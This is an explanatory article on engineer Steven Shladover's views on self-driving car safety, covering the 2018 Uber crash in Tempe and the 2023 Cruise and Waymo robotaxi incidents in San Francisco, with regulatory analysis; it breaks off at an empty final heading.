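# Steven Shladover on the 2018 Uber crash and robotaxi safety incidents

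## Who Steven Shladover is and what he argued before the 2018 crash

Steven E. Shladover is an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied automated road vehicles since 1973. Most of his research concerns cars, buses and trucks that exchange data with one another and with road infrastructure. He has also argued, in articles, talks and interviews for the general public, that self-driving cars are much harder to make safe than their developers' publicity suggests.

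Two episodes bear on that argument. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots*, this was the first reported case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. In August 2023, California regulators let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers around the clock in driverless cars in San Francisco. Reports of Cruise cars behaving erratically followed almost immediately, according to Scientific American's *‘Robo-Taxi Takeover’ Hits Speed Bumps* (2023). Shladover had set out most of his position before either episode, chiefly in a June 2016 magazine article.

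### Career

Shladover earned all his degrees in mechanical engineering at MIT, where he began working on vehicle automation in his theses. He then spent eleven years in industry, working on transportation systems and on software for control engineers. By the mid-1980s he was helping to found the California PATH program (Partners for Advanced Transportation Technology) at Berkeley, according to the University of Florence's *Steven Shladover*, a biography from his working years. He joined its staff in 1989 and retired as its program manager for mobility in November 2017 (Transportation Research Board, 2023), four months before the Tempe crash.

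From 1994 to 1998 he managed PATH's share of the National Automated Highway Systems Consortium, leading a team of thirty in a project of nine organizations. The project's engineers wanted cars to drive themselves on highways where vehicles and roadway communicated. In a 1997 demonstration, PATH ran its cars as a platoon, a closely spaced line under automatic control. He later led PATH's work on bus and truck platoons and on cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed using data radioed from the vehicles ahead.

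Shladover criticizes the industry as someone who wants automation to succeed. In a lecture at Halmstad University in Sweden, reported in Scientific American's *The Road to Self-Driving Cars* (2016), he said, "Automated driving is not an end in itself," and called it a tool for solving transportation problems. He spent decades working on vehicles that cooperate by radio, and he favors that approach. He describes vehicles without radio links as "deaf-mute" drivers, while many of the developers whose optimism he disputes say their cars don't need the links. His preference plainly has some influence on his view of what to build first, but his objections about software and proof don't depend on it.

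### Levels of automation and who is responsible for the driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that do the whole driving task, at least under some conditions, without a human watching the road. The term is defined in J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014 and last revised in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The "driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go, as the American National Standards Institute explains (ANSI, 2018). Shladover has long been involved with this terminology, and he leads the US delegation to the international working group that prepared the 2021 revision with SAE. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes that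 collaboration.

SAE sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5. Shladover illustrated levels 1 to 5 in *Practical Challenges to Deploying Highly Automated Vehicles* (2018), the slides for a talk in Göteborg, Sweden.

| SAE level | Shladover's examples | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adaptive cruise control or lane keeping | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
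| 2 | Both together, as in highway assistance from Tesla or Mercedes | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | A "pilot" for freeway traffic jams | May read or surf the web, but must be ready to take over |
| 4 | A highway pilot, a shuttle on a closed campus, valet parking in a garage | May sleep |
| 5 | A taxi that can go anywhere | Nothing; the car needs no driver |

CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes levels 3 and 4 by how they handle faults or conditions outside their design. A level 3 system returns control to the driver after some warning, while a level 4 system must always handle the problem itself, for instance by stopping the car in a safe place. In exchange, a level 4 system is limited in where and when it works. Engineers call the permitted roads, places, speeds, weather and lighting the system's operational design domain, which differs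 from system to system. Only level 5 has no such limits.

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car that an ADS drives, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Cruise's and Waymo's robotaxis are level 4 vehicles that stay within an area the company has mapped in detail. When one gets stuck, a person at a control center can send it advice or instructions, which engineers call remote assistance.

Before a company removes the human driver, it tests the car with a safety driver, an employee in the car who watches the road and takes over when the automation fails. These test cars are hard to place in the table because SAE International defines each level by the roles that the designers intend for human and machine. A prototype can therefore count as level 4 even though its safety driver has to watch the road as closely as the driver of a level 2 car. Uber's car in Tempe was such a prototype.

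### The quarrel over words

In July 2012, Shladover told a Transportation Research Board conference that engineers should say "automated" and not "autonomous". He argued that autonomy means self-government, and cars do not govern themselves. Google's team similarly joked at the time that a truly autonomous car might take you to the beach when you told it to take you to work, according to WonderHowTo's *Driverless, Autonomous, Self-Driving*.

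In *Road Vehicle Automation History, Opportunities and Challenges* (2015), another set of slides, he supported this case with dictionary entries and counted four common uses of "autonomous", three of them wrong. In *Definition of Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Concepts for Evaluation* (2017), a presentation for the US Department of Energy, he reserved the word for vehicles without data links to others, as the opposite of "cooperative". In that sense, a car with ordinary adaptive cruise control is autonomous, although its driver does nearly everything. He also listed "self-driving" among the misleading terms and remarked of "driverless": "but generally they're not!" That was a fair description of the cars of 2015, but robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the front.

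Shladover treats the wording as a safety matter. In September 2017 he told the Australian trade publication GoAuto, in *Hard yards ahead for developers of driverless tech* (2017), that several people had died in Teslas because the company's hype led them to trust Autopilot, a level 2 system, as something more. That is a strong claim about what particular drivers believed, and he gave the interviewer no evidence for it. Still, Waymo later reasoned similarly in *Why you’ll hear us say autonomous driving* (2021), where it gave up the term "self-driving" because some carmakers' loose use of it could tempt people to take their hands off the wheel.

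Waymo's replacement term was "autonomous", which Shladover also rejects. The people who write the standards reject it too, and one of them told Mobility Engineering that J3016 had deprecated the word "right from day one". But opponents of the word had probably lost the argument by 2012. At the conference where Shladover made his case, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that regulations had already adopted "autonomous".

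### The 2016 article

Shladover's fullest statement before the crash is *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, which *Scientific American* published in June 2016. He was responding to forecasts like that of Carlos Ghosn, then head of Nissan, who said automated cars would be on the road by 2020. Shladover wrote that marketers worded their claims to allow several interpretations, journalists had reason to pick the most exciting one, and expectations spiralled. The public was picturing level 5 automation when only level 4 was within reach.

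Shladover argued that an ADS should be at least as safe as human drivers, who have serious crashes far less often than most people suppose. Its software would have to be far more dependable than a laptop's, because a delay of a tenth of a second can be dangerous in traffic. Formal methods, which he likened to mathematical proofs for computer programs, worked only for very simple applications, and checking the code after writing it was no easier. He wrote that about half the cost of a new aircraft goes into verifying and validating its software, which is simpler than an automated car's would be. An autopilot seldom has to deal with more than one or two other aircraft and has tens of seconds to act, while an automated car must follow dozens of objects and decide in fractions of a second.

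He quantified this comparison in his 2015 slides and again in 2018. He scored seven differences between road and air automation in powers of ten: 4 for the number of vehicles in a region, 3 for the precision with which a car must measure distances, 2 for the shorter time to respond, 3 for the much lower price that buyers will accept, 1 each for the number of objects to track and the precision of speed measurements, and minus 4 for the larger production run. The scores add up to 10, which would make the road problem ten billion times harder. The sum is best taken as a rhetorical device, because it treats price and production volume as the same kind of multiplier as reaction time, and difficulties don't necessarily multiply in this way.

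Even with sound code, a manufacturer must satisfy insurers, regulators and customers that the whole car is safe. Shladover considered the usual acceptance tests useless for this because they would require driving impractical distances. The sensors also have to produce almost no false negatives (real hazards that the system misses) and very few false positives (harmless objects that it treats as hazards). These requirements conflict, which Shladover's Göteborg slides illustrate with a brick in the path of a tire, which is dangerous but hard to see, and a metallized balloon, which is harmless but conspicuous. If engineers make the system more sensitive to detect the brick, the car is more likely to brake hard for the balloon.

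He considered two solutions and rejected both. Aircraft makers guard against failure by installing duplicate equipment, but ordinary buyers could not afford a car built that way. Machine learning would let a system improve with experience, but he objected that it is nondeterministic, so two identical cars would behave differently after a year in different traffic. This objection applies only to cars that keep learning after they leave the factory, and a company can avoid the problem by training its software centrally and loading the same version into every car. Central training does not resolve a related concern from his 2015 slides, where he noted that designers cannot foresee every hazard or predict how a learning system will act when one arises.

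Shladover was arguing, in effect, that in 2016 nobody knew how to show in advance that such a car was safe, which does not mean that every such car was dangerous. A developer could answer that regulators don't require such proof from human drivers, and that a record built up slowly under easy conditions might serve instead. Shladover himself recommended a similar gradual approach, starting in tightly constrained operational design domains and relaxing the limits as the technology improved.

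### The forecasts

The article's best-known prediction is that cars able to drive in every situation "will not be here until 2075". Shladover explained that he used to say level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, but people began quoting him as saying it would arrive in 2040, so he moved the date. He added that it could come sooner, "but not by much". In his 2015 slides he had written "many decades", and the latest category on his chart of personal estimates was a date well after 2040. The year 2075 therefore means "very far off" and is not a precise, calculated forecast. The robotaxis of 2026 do not refute the prediction, since they work only within limits.

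Level 3 he thought might never happen outside slow traffic jams, because of the difficulty of regaining a driver's attention in an emergency. Level 4 he expected within ten years, and he was specific about where:

- parking garages closed to pedestrians and ordinary cars, where cars would park themselves;
- campuses, business parks and pedestrian zones, with slow shuttles;
- separate lanes for buses and trucks;
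- mapped stretches of freeway, probably in fair weather only, for private cars.

The last, he thought, would probably be the most widespread.

Ten years later, Shladover had proved right about the level of automation but wrong about the main setting. By July 2026 Waymo had driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, as Walford reported in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (2026). These are large cities, the sort of place where, according to a joke in the article, people should probably just walk or take the subway. Robotaxis have had more trouble on freeways than he expected. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from every freeway in the state after its cars drove into an active construction closure, according to Walford's *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (2026). Shladover had, however, begun to revise his list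 before the Tempe crash. In 2015 he gave the automated taxi as an example of level 5, but in his June 2017 Department of Energy presentation he recommended studying a low-speed urban taxi as a level 4 concept.

### A warning in September 2017

In the GoAuto interview, a little under six months before Herzberg's death, Shladover came closer to predicting something like it than he did in the article. He said California had asked PATH whether it could design an acceptance test for automated vehicles, like a driver's license exam. PATH answered, as he retold it, "Sorry, that's not possible," because a test complex enough to give real assurance would be unmanageable. Congress was considering a bill that would stop states from regulating automation, and he worried that the bill set no performance requirements of its own.

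Shladover said that some companies had engineered their systems thoroughly, but that others were technically incompetent "fly-by-night operators" who would put a vehicle on the road "that is going to kill people", and that nothing in the bill would stop them. The industry had created an image of perfection that it could not live up to, he said, and public opinion could turn very quickly if automated vehicles began killing children. After forty years in the field, he did not want to see that backlash. He did not name Uber, and his remarks were about regulation, not any one company's test program.

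### What he has said in public about failures

Shladover's public comments on failures consist of the two *Scientific American* articles, from 2016 and 2021, along with talks and interviews with the press and on podcasts, and much of this material is general argument. In the second article, *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, he reviews the failed predictions of the previous five years, explains why cars without a driver on board will still need remote human support, and asks how safe is safe enough, but he names no crash. In September 2023, when a *Scientific American* reporter asked whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers, he replied that the public did not have enough data to judge.

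He has sometimes explained particular incidents. In the GoAuto interview, he explained the Tesla deaths and also attributed several rear-end collisions involving Google's test cars to the cars' cautious driving. He said they waited for seconds at stop signs where California drivers barely slow down, and the drivers behind did not expect it.

It is less clear what Shladover said about the Tempe crash. Scientific American's news report on the crash quoted four other academics but not him. He gave the Göteborg talk on May 14, 2018, eight weeks after Herzberg died, and a talk with the same title at the University of California, Davis, that October. In January 2019 he spoke on similar themes to the MIT Club of Northern California (2019). The Göteborg slides cover missed hazards, pedestrians and the difficulty of certifying a system as safe enough at length. They contain no reference to the crash,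 though he may have spoken about it during the talk.

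## The Tempe crash and the limits of safety drivers

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted the Volvo into a test car, and the car's automated driving system (ADS) was driving an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

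### The last six seconds

Uber's software combined readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recorded movements and the usual goal of that type of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane.

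These predictions depended on the classification. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's recorded movements. It treated anything in the "other" class as stationary. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The NTSB's timeline shows that it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

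| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the Volvo's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the left lane |
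| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the Volvo's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the Volvo's lane; too late to steer around her; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

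The radar first detected Herzberg when the Volvo was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road from left to right. The car slowed from about 45 mph in the final seconds, mainly because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

### The missing brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity, or braking that increased faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay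 because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not alert the safety driver when the delay began.

If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed. Only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software recognized the emergency. Police found in tests that the Volvo could brake about 30 percent harder than Uber allowed.

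The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfectly working sensors, but a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, supported the finding. A standard XC90 approached a dummy pushing a bicycle and either missed it or slowed substantially before hitting it.

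The incompatibility was also fixable. By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

### The safety driver and her employer

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. A television program was streaming to her account throughout the trip. A police report described by Sherman (2018) identified it as the talent show *The Voice*. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and braked only after hitting Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events, but its records showed no interaction at the time.

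According to IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*, Tempe's police chief had cautiously suggested after seeing the dashcam video that neither a human nor a computer could have avoided the crash. The NTSB disagreed. Its investigators visited the street at night and found visibility considerably better than in the video. The Volvo was leaving a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and even a careful driver might not have looked toward her at that point. Allowing for this, the investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

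The NTSB therefore concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. It named three contributing failures by Uber: it did not adequately assess risk, oversee safety drivers effectively, or take measures to keep them from becoming complacent. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organization manages danger. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

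Marc Green disputes this ranking on Visual Expert. He judges responsibility by who had the time and knowledge to prevent the crash, and concludes that both Uber and Herzberg had a far better opportunity than Vasquez. In *Death By Uber 1*, he points out that prosecutors nevertheless charged Vasquez while Uber escaped all liability. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its evidence supports much of his argument about Uber. The company had months to reconsider the braking delay, and it trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers while running software that did not account for them. However, Vasquez's distraction was not a momentary lapse, since she had also looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road during her previous lap.

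Uber could have found out from the camera pointed at her, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Through these occasional checks, Uber still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, the testing group had engineers working on system safety but no separate division or manager for operational safety.

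Sherman quotes another warning, from an internal email, that in February 2018 a car was "damaged nearly every other day". Uber's records, as reported by the NTSB, list only 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the email's figure also included minor damage or cars under human control.

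### Arizona's rules and Shladover's work on regulation

Arizona required almost nothing of a company that tested with a safety driver. An executive order from 2015 required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct it if necessary. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement about safety and compliance from companies testing cars with no one inside, but Uber always had someone in the car, so it never had to file one. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

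Since 2014, California had required testing permits, trained safety drivers, and reports of crashes and disengagements (moments when the automation stops and the human drives). Shladover helped shape that approach through PATH, which advised the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on its rules. He and his PATH colleague Christopher Nowakowski wrote in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* that the department had to encourage innovation while protecting travelers from "immature implementations of the technology". The phrase fits Uber's car well, though they were describing a regulator's general task.

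Shladover told Fortune (2014) that national rules were needed but that "the legislative process is very slow". Five years later, the NTSB found that federal regulators still had no safety standards for automated driving systems and only invited companies to submit safety self-assessments. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended making the assessments compulsory and having federal officials evaluate them.

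In *Regulatory challenges for road vehicle automation*, Shladover and Nowakowski (2019) argued that responsibility for crashes must shift from drivers toward manufacturers because an automated driving system takes over watching traffic and making decisions. This does not settle who was responsible in Tempe, since a test car's safety driver must still watch traffic.

### False alarms and missed hazards

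Shladover does not appear to have commented in the press on the Tempe crash, but his lecture in Göteborg eight weeks later discussed how readily a car should react to a possible hazard, a problem Uber's engineers had faced.

Shladover had described the conflict between false negatives and false positives in 2016, and in the slides he added practical advice. He recommended limiting speed for safety, which helps the sensors tell objects apart, and wrote, "When in doubt, stop". But the car also has to avoid needless emergency braking and travel fast enough to be useful. Drive Sweden's *A pioneer in autonomous vehicles* (2018), the organizer's report on the lecture, quotes him as saying that the system "needs to detect everything" to be very safe, but only threats to be functional.

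Uber had a problem with false alarms. In CityLab's *Former Uber Backup Driver* (2018), a former safety driver said the cars sometimes braked for steam rising from the road. Needless braking can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. In 25 of the 37 incidents in Uber's records, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed a false alarm.

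Shladover did not apply his trade-off to Uber, but the company's design choices partly fit it. He advised stopping when in doubt, whereas Uber's action suppression made the software wait and left doubtful cases to the safety driver. A week before his lecture, Fortune (2018) described a report in The Information in which Uber executives indicated that the software was too likely to dismiss objects in its path. Uber's changes after the crash also support his point about speed. The company removed the delay, cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased.

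The trade-off explains the last second of the crash better than the four seconds before it. The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict where she was going because it kept discarding her recorded movements. Uber could have kept them without accepting more false alarms. It later made that change and simulated the crash with its new software, which recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Such a test is easier to pass when engineers already know what went wrong, but the result suggests that much of the failure came from poor design. Shladover's slides listed predicting other road users' movements as a separate challenge, which matches the Tempe crash more closely than the trade-off does. Uber disabled Volvo's brakes for different reasons, radar interference and conflicting commands.

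### Can a paid driver stay alert?

Uber could tolerate software that sometimes failed to brake because it expected the safety driver to brake instead. Shladover had questioned whether humans could be relied on for this in his 2016 Scientific American article, which described the "very real problem" of recapturing a driver's attention in an emergency when the driver has "zoned out" watching the scenery or fallen asleep. Representatives of some carmakers had told him that the problem was so hard that they would not attempt level 3.

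He was writing about customers in level 3 cars, who may look away until the car signals them to take over. A safety driver must watch constantly and may get no useful warning, as in Tempe, where the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But a company can train, supervise and dismiss safety drivers, because they are employees. Their main difficulty is staying attentive for hours, rather than returning their attention to the road when alerted.

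Research on other kinds of automation suggests this is very difficult. The NTSB cites studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring in which people became complacent and supervised automated systems poorly, and were worse at noticing failures when failures were rare. A safety driver may therefore become less dependable as the software improves. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, told CityLab that an early form of adaptive cruise control was in some ways safer to test because it failed often enough to keep drivers watching.

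Uber's experience followed this pattern. In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on a loop in Tempe. A former safety driver there, whom Uber had fired for using his phone, later told CityLab that he could go one or two hours without having to take over. He said he was tempted to look away because the car would probably react. Ryan Kelley, another former employee, recalled that his attention faded some hours into a night shift. Kelley had also lost his job and was bitter about it, but both men's accounts agree with the research.

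Vasquez is a less clear example. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, yet she put her phone in the console before setting out and was streaming a program before the car reached a public road. A critic could reasonably call that misconduct, and both former employees thought she bore much of the blame. But Uber's infrequent checks still caught 18 people breaking the same rule, so the company could not treat such behavior as exceptional. The Tempe crash is good evidence that a company cannot rely on an unsupervised safety driver, but weaker evidence about a well-supervised one.

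### Better supervision

Supporters of safety drivers accept that the practice is imperfect. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* concedes that testing puts the public at risk and asks whether the risk is tolerable, noting that society also allows teenage learners on the road. Axios' *Amid AV safety concerns, regulators focus on humans behind the wheel* (2018) treats automation failures as a normal part of testing and argues for rules requiring trained, alert humans to catch them. On this view, the way to keep drivers attentive is to improve their working conditions and supervision.

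Uber's safety drivers worked shifts of eight to ten hours, often repeating the same loop, according to CityLab. Until the fall of 2017, a second employee sat in the front passenger seat and took notes on the car's behavior. Uber then had the driver take the notes on a simplified tablet, which allowed the company to put more test cars on the road. A spokesperson said the second person had never been responsible for safety, but Kelley said this colleague had watched the sidewalks and helped the driver stay alert. Raj Rajkumar, who leads research on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated that Herzberg might have lived if the safety driver had seen her even half a second earlier.

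When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed nearly all of this, as the NTSB describes:

- Two employees rode in each car, and the one in the passenger seat both took notes and watched the road.
- A camera monitored the driver's gaze, sounded a chime after several seconds of looking away, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Nobody spent more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. The old limit was ten hours, with a compulsory break after four and a half.
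- A new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, took charge of training and operational safety.

Pennsylvania adopted similar ideas in its July 2018 guidance, which called for either a second person in the front of any car tested above 25 mph or enhanced training for a lone driver. By late 2019 all six companies testing there were using two people, although the permit scheme was voluntary. California's rule is more general. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, as of January 2025, a test driver who is not physically controlling the car must be actively monitoring it and able to take over.

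These measures would very likely have prevented Vasquez from watching television for an entire trip. It is less clear whether they can keep an honest but bored employee alert. A camera can show where someone is looking but not whether they are paying attention, and a second employee can become complacent too. The NTSB concluded only that the combination of a second person and gaze monitoring "begins to address" Uber's deficiencies in oversight. Its report contains no measurements of how quickly the newly supervised drivers noticed failures, and at that time Uber was driving only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

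The reforms are also expensive, because they at least double the number of people in each car and shorten the time each person can drive. Robotaxi companies eventually avoid both the cost and the attention problem by removing the safety driver, which leaves nobody in the car to correct the software when it is wrong.

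## San Francisco's robotaxis and the charge of premature deployment

By the summer of 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, were running cars in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On August 10, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides at any hour. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both could already offer free rides around the clock. But fares gave them a reason to grow, and the commission set no limit on the size of their fleets.

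Cruise then had about 300 cars in the city at night and 100 by day, and Waymo had 250, according to California Globe. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commission that the cars were not "ready for primetime" and cited 34 incidents, the local news site The Frisc later reported. The companies replied that they had unblemished safety records, according to Insurance Journal's *Two Rival Robotaxi Services OK’d to Operate Throughout San Francisco* (2023). Both sides could be right, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anyone. Six days after the vote, the city asked the commission to pause its decision, the San Francisco City Attorney (2023) announced.

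### Stalled cars and a fire truck

On August 12, ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighborhood and blocked two one-way streets. Cruise said heavy phone use at a music festival had limited the wireless bandwidth, which delayed the remote staff who would have moved the cars. Four days later, a Cruise car drove through traffic cones into wet concrete. The same month, a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and a burning car, and firefighters had to carry their hose around it. The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* describes all three incidents and includes Waymo's reply that its cars met active emergency vehicles about once every 100 miles and that the "vast majority" of these encounters went smoothly.

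On August 17, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the car's passenger went to the hospital. The truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which a Cruise manager said made its path harder to predict. Hetzner (2023), in *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off*, called that "little excuse", since carmakers and regulators had worried for years about emergency vehicles, which may legally break traffic rules. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and the company agreed.

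San Francisco's transportation agency counted 877 robotaxi incidents in 2023, The Frisc reported. The monthly count peaked at 200 in August and fell to 10 in November, after Cruise had left the streets. The agency relied heavily on social media for its count, so the peak may partly reflect public attention. But Waymo, whose fleet had been similar in size to Cruise's, operated throughout, so the drop suggests that Cruise's cars caused most of the incidents.

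A few weeks later, in September 2023, Shladover made his one known comment on the San Francisco services, a remark to Scientific American about missing data. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the more serious crash in October, on Waymo's later troubles or on Tesla's robotaxi service. His case about deployment therefore rests on general arguments he made mainly in 2018 and 2021.

### The pedestrian dragged in October 2023

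Fortune (2024) reported that a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets at 9:29 p.m. on October 2. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled toward the curb at about 7 mph and dragged her 20 feet. It came to rest with a rear wheel on her leg, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) by Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety.

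The Nissan's driver started this crash and fled, and the sequence of events was rare. But the Cruise car moved toward the curb because the company had programmed its cars to pull over, apparently with no exception for a person underneath, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A human driver would probably have stayed put, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) points out. In his 2018 Göteborg slides, Shladover had warned of "new crashes caused by automation", including some in "strange circumstances the system designer could not anticipate". The dragging fits the first phrase better than the second, because people sometimes end up under ordinary cars too, and Cruise could have planned for that.

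Cruise then failed to give everyone a full account of what had happened. The video it first showed reporters covered only the events up to the collision. The company said it had wanted to prove that its car did not start the crash and to help the police find the Nissan's driver. It also said it had shown regulators the full video the next day. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, confirmed this, but the DMV said it had not seen the dragging. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing a rule against misrepresenting safety information. According to Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown*, Cruise also submitted a false report to federal regulators.

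Cruise took all 950 of its driverless cars off American roads, and both founders resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that at a hearing in February 2024, a California administrative judge compared the company to Eddie Haskell, a two-faced character in an old television comedy. State regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful, and the company paid the injured woman roughly $10 million. GM closed Cruise in December 2024.

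The August incidents are better evidence than the company's end that the technology was deployed prematurely, because festivals, wet concrete and fire trucks are part of normal city life. The Frisc calls the failure to provide the full video the "final straw" for regulators, and the company might have kept its permit or regained it sooner if it had been more candid.

### "Crawl before they can walk"

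In a 2021 article for Scientific American, Shladover again called for gradual deployment, comparing automated driving systems to children, who must learn to "crawl before they can walk". He argued that developers should perfect the systems in simple surroundings before exposing them to unpredictable pedestrians and cyclists, or to heavy rain, snow and fog.

This rule conflicts with the economics of robotaxis. Shladover noted that demand for ride-hailing is strongest in dense cities, which are also the hardest places to automate driving. Developers can also mistake early success for near completion. In Göteborg, he illustrated this by comparing development to a trip up Mount Everest. A system that handles 90 percent of the situations it will meet is like a traveler who has flown from San Francisco to New Delhi. At 99.99 percent, the traveler has hiked up to base camp, "and now comes the really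 hard work!" The summit, which represents the performance of an average skilled driver, is at 99.99999999 percent. The exact figure depends on how one counts situations, but the comparison explains how a car can perform well on most trips and still be far from ready.

The two San Francisco companies provide a rough test of his rule. Waymo made its first driverless trip in Austin in 2015, then tested for five more years before selling driverless rides in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, Arizona, according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*. Cruise made its first driverless trip in San Francisco in November 2021, and within two years had hundreds of cars in several cities. Other developers generally blamed Cruise's troubles on scaling up too quickly. San Francisco's incident counts support that explanation, though those developers had an interest in distancing themselves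 from a disgraced competitor.

However, Cruise could also claim to have expanded in stages, since it ran three times as many cars at night as during the day, when traffic is heavier. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the day after the August vote that there were "no shortcuts". Waymo's former head, John Krafcik, used the same words that November to explain why companies should launch with care. Shladover's rule is sensible, but it does not specify what a company must demonstrate before moving to the next stage, so nearly any company can say it is following the rule.

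### Fear of missing out

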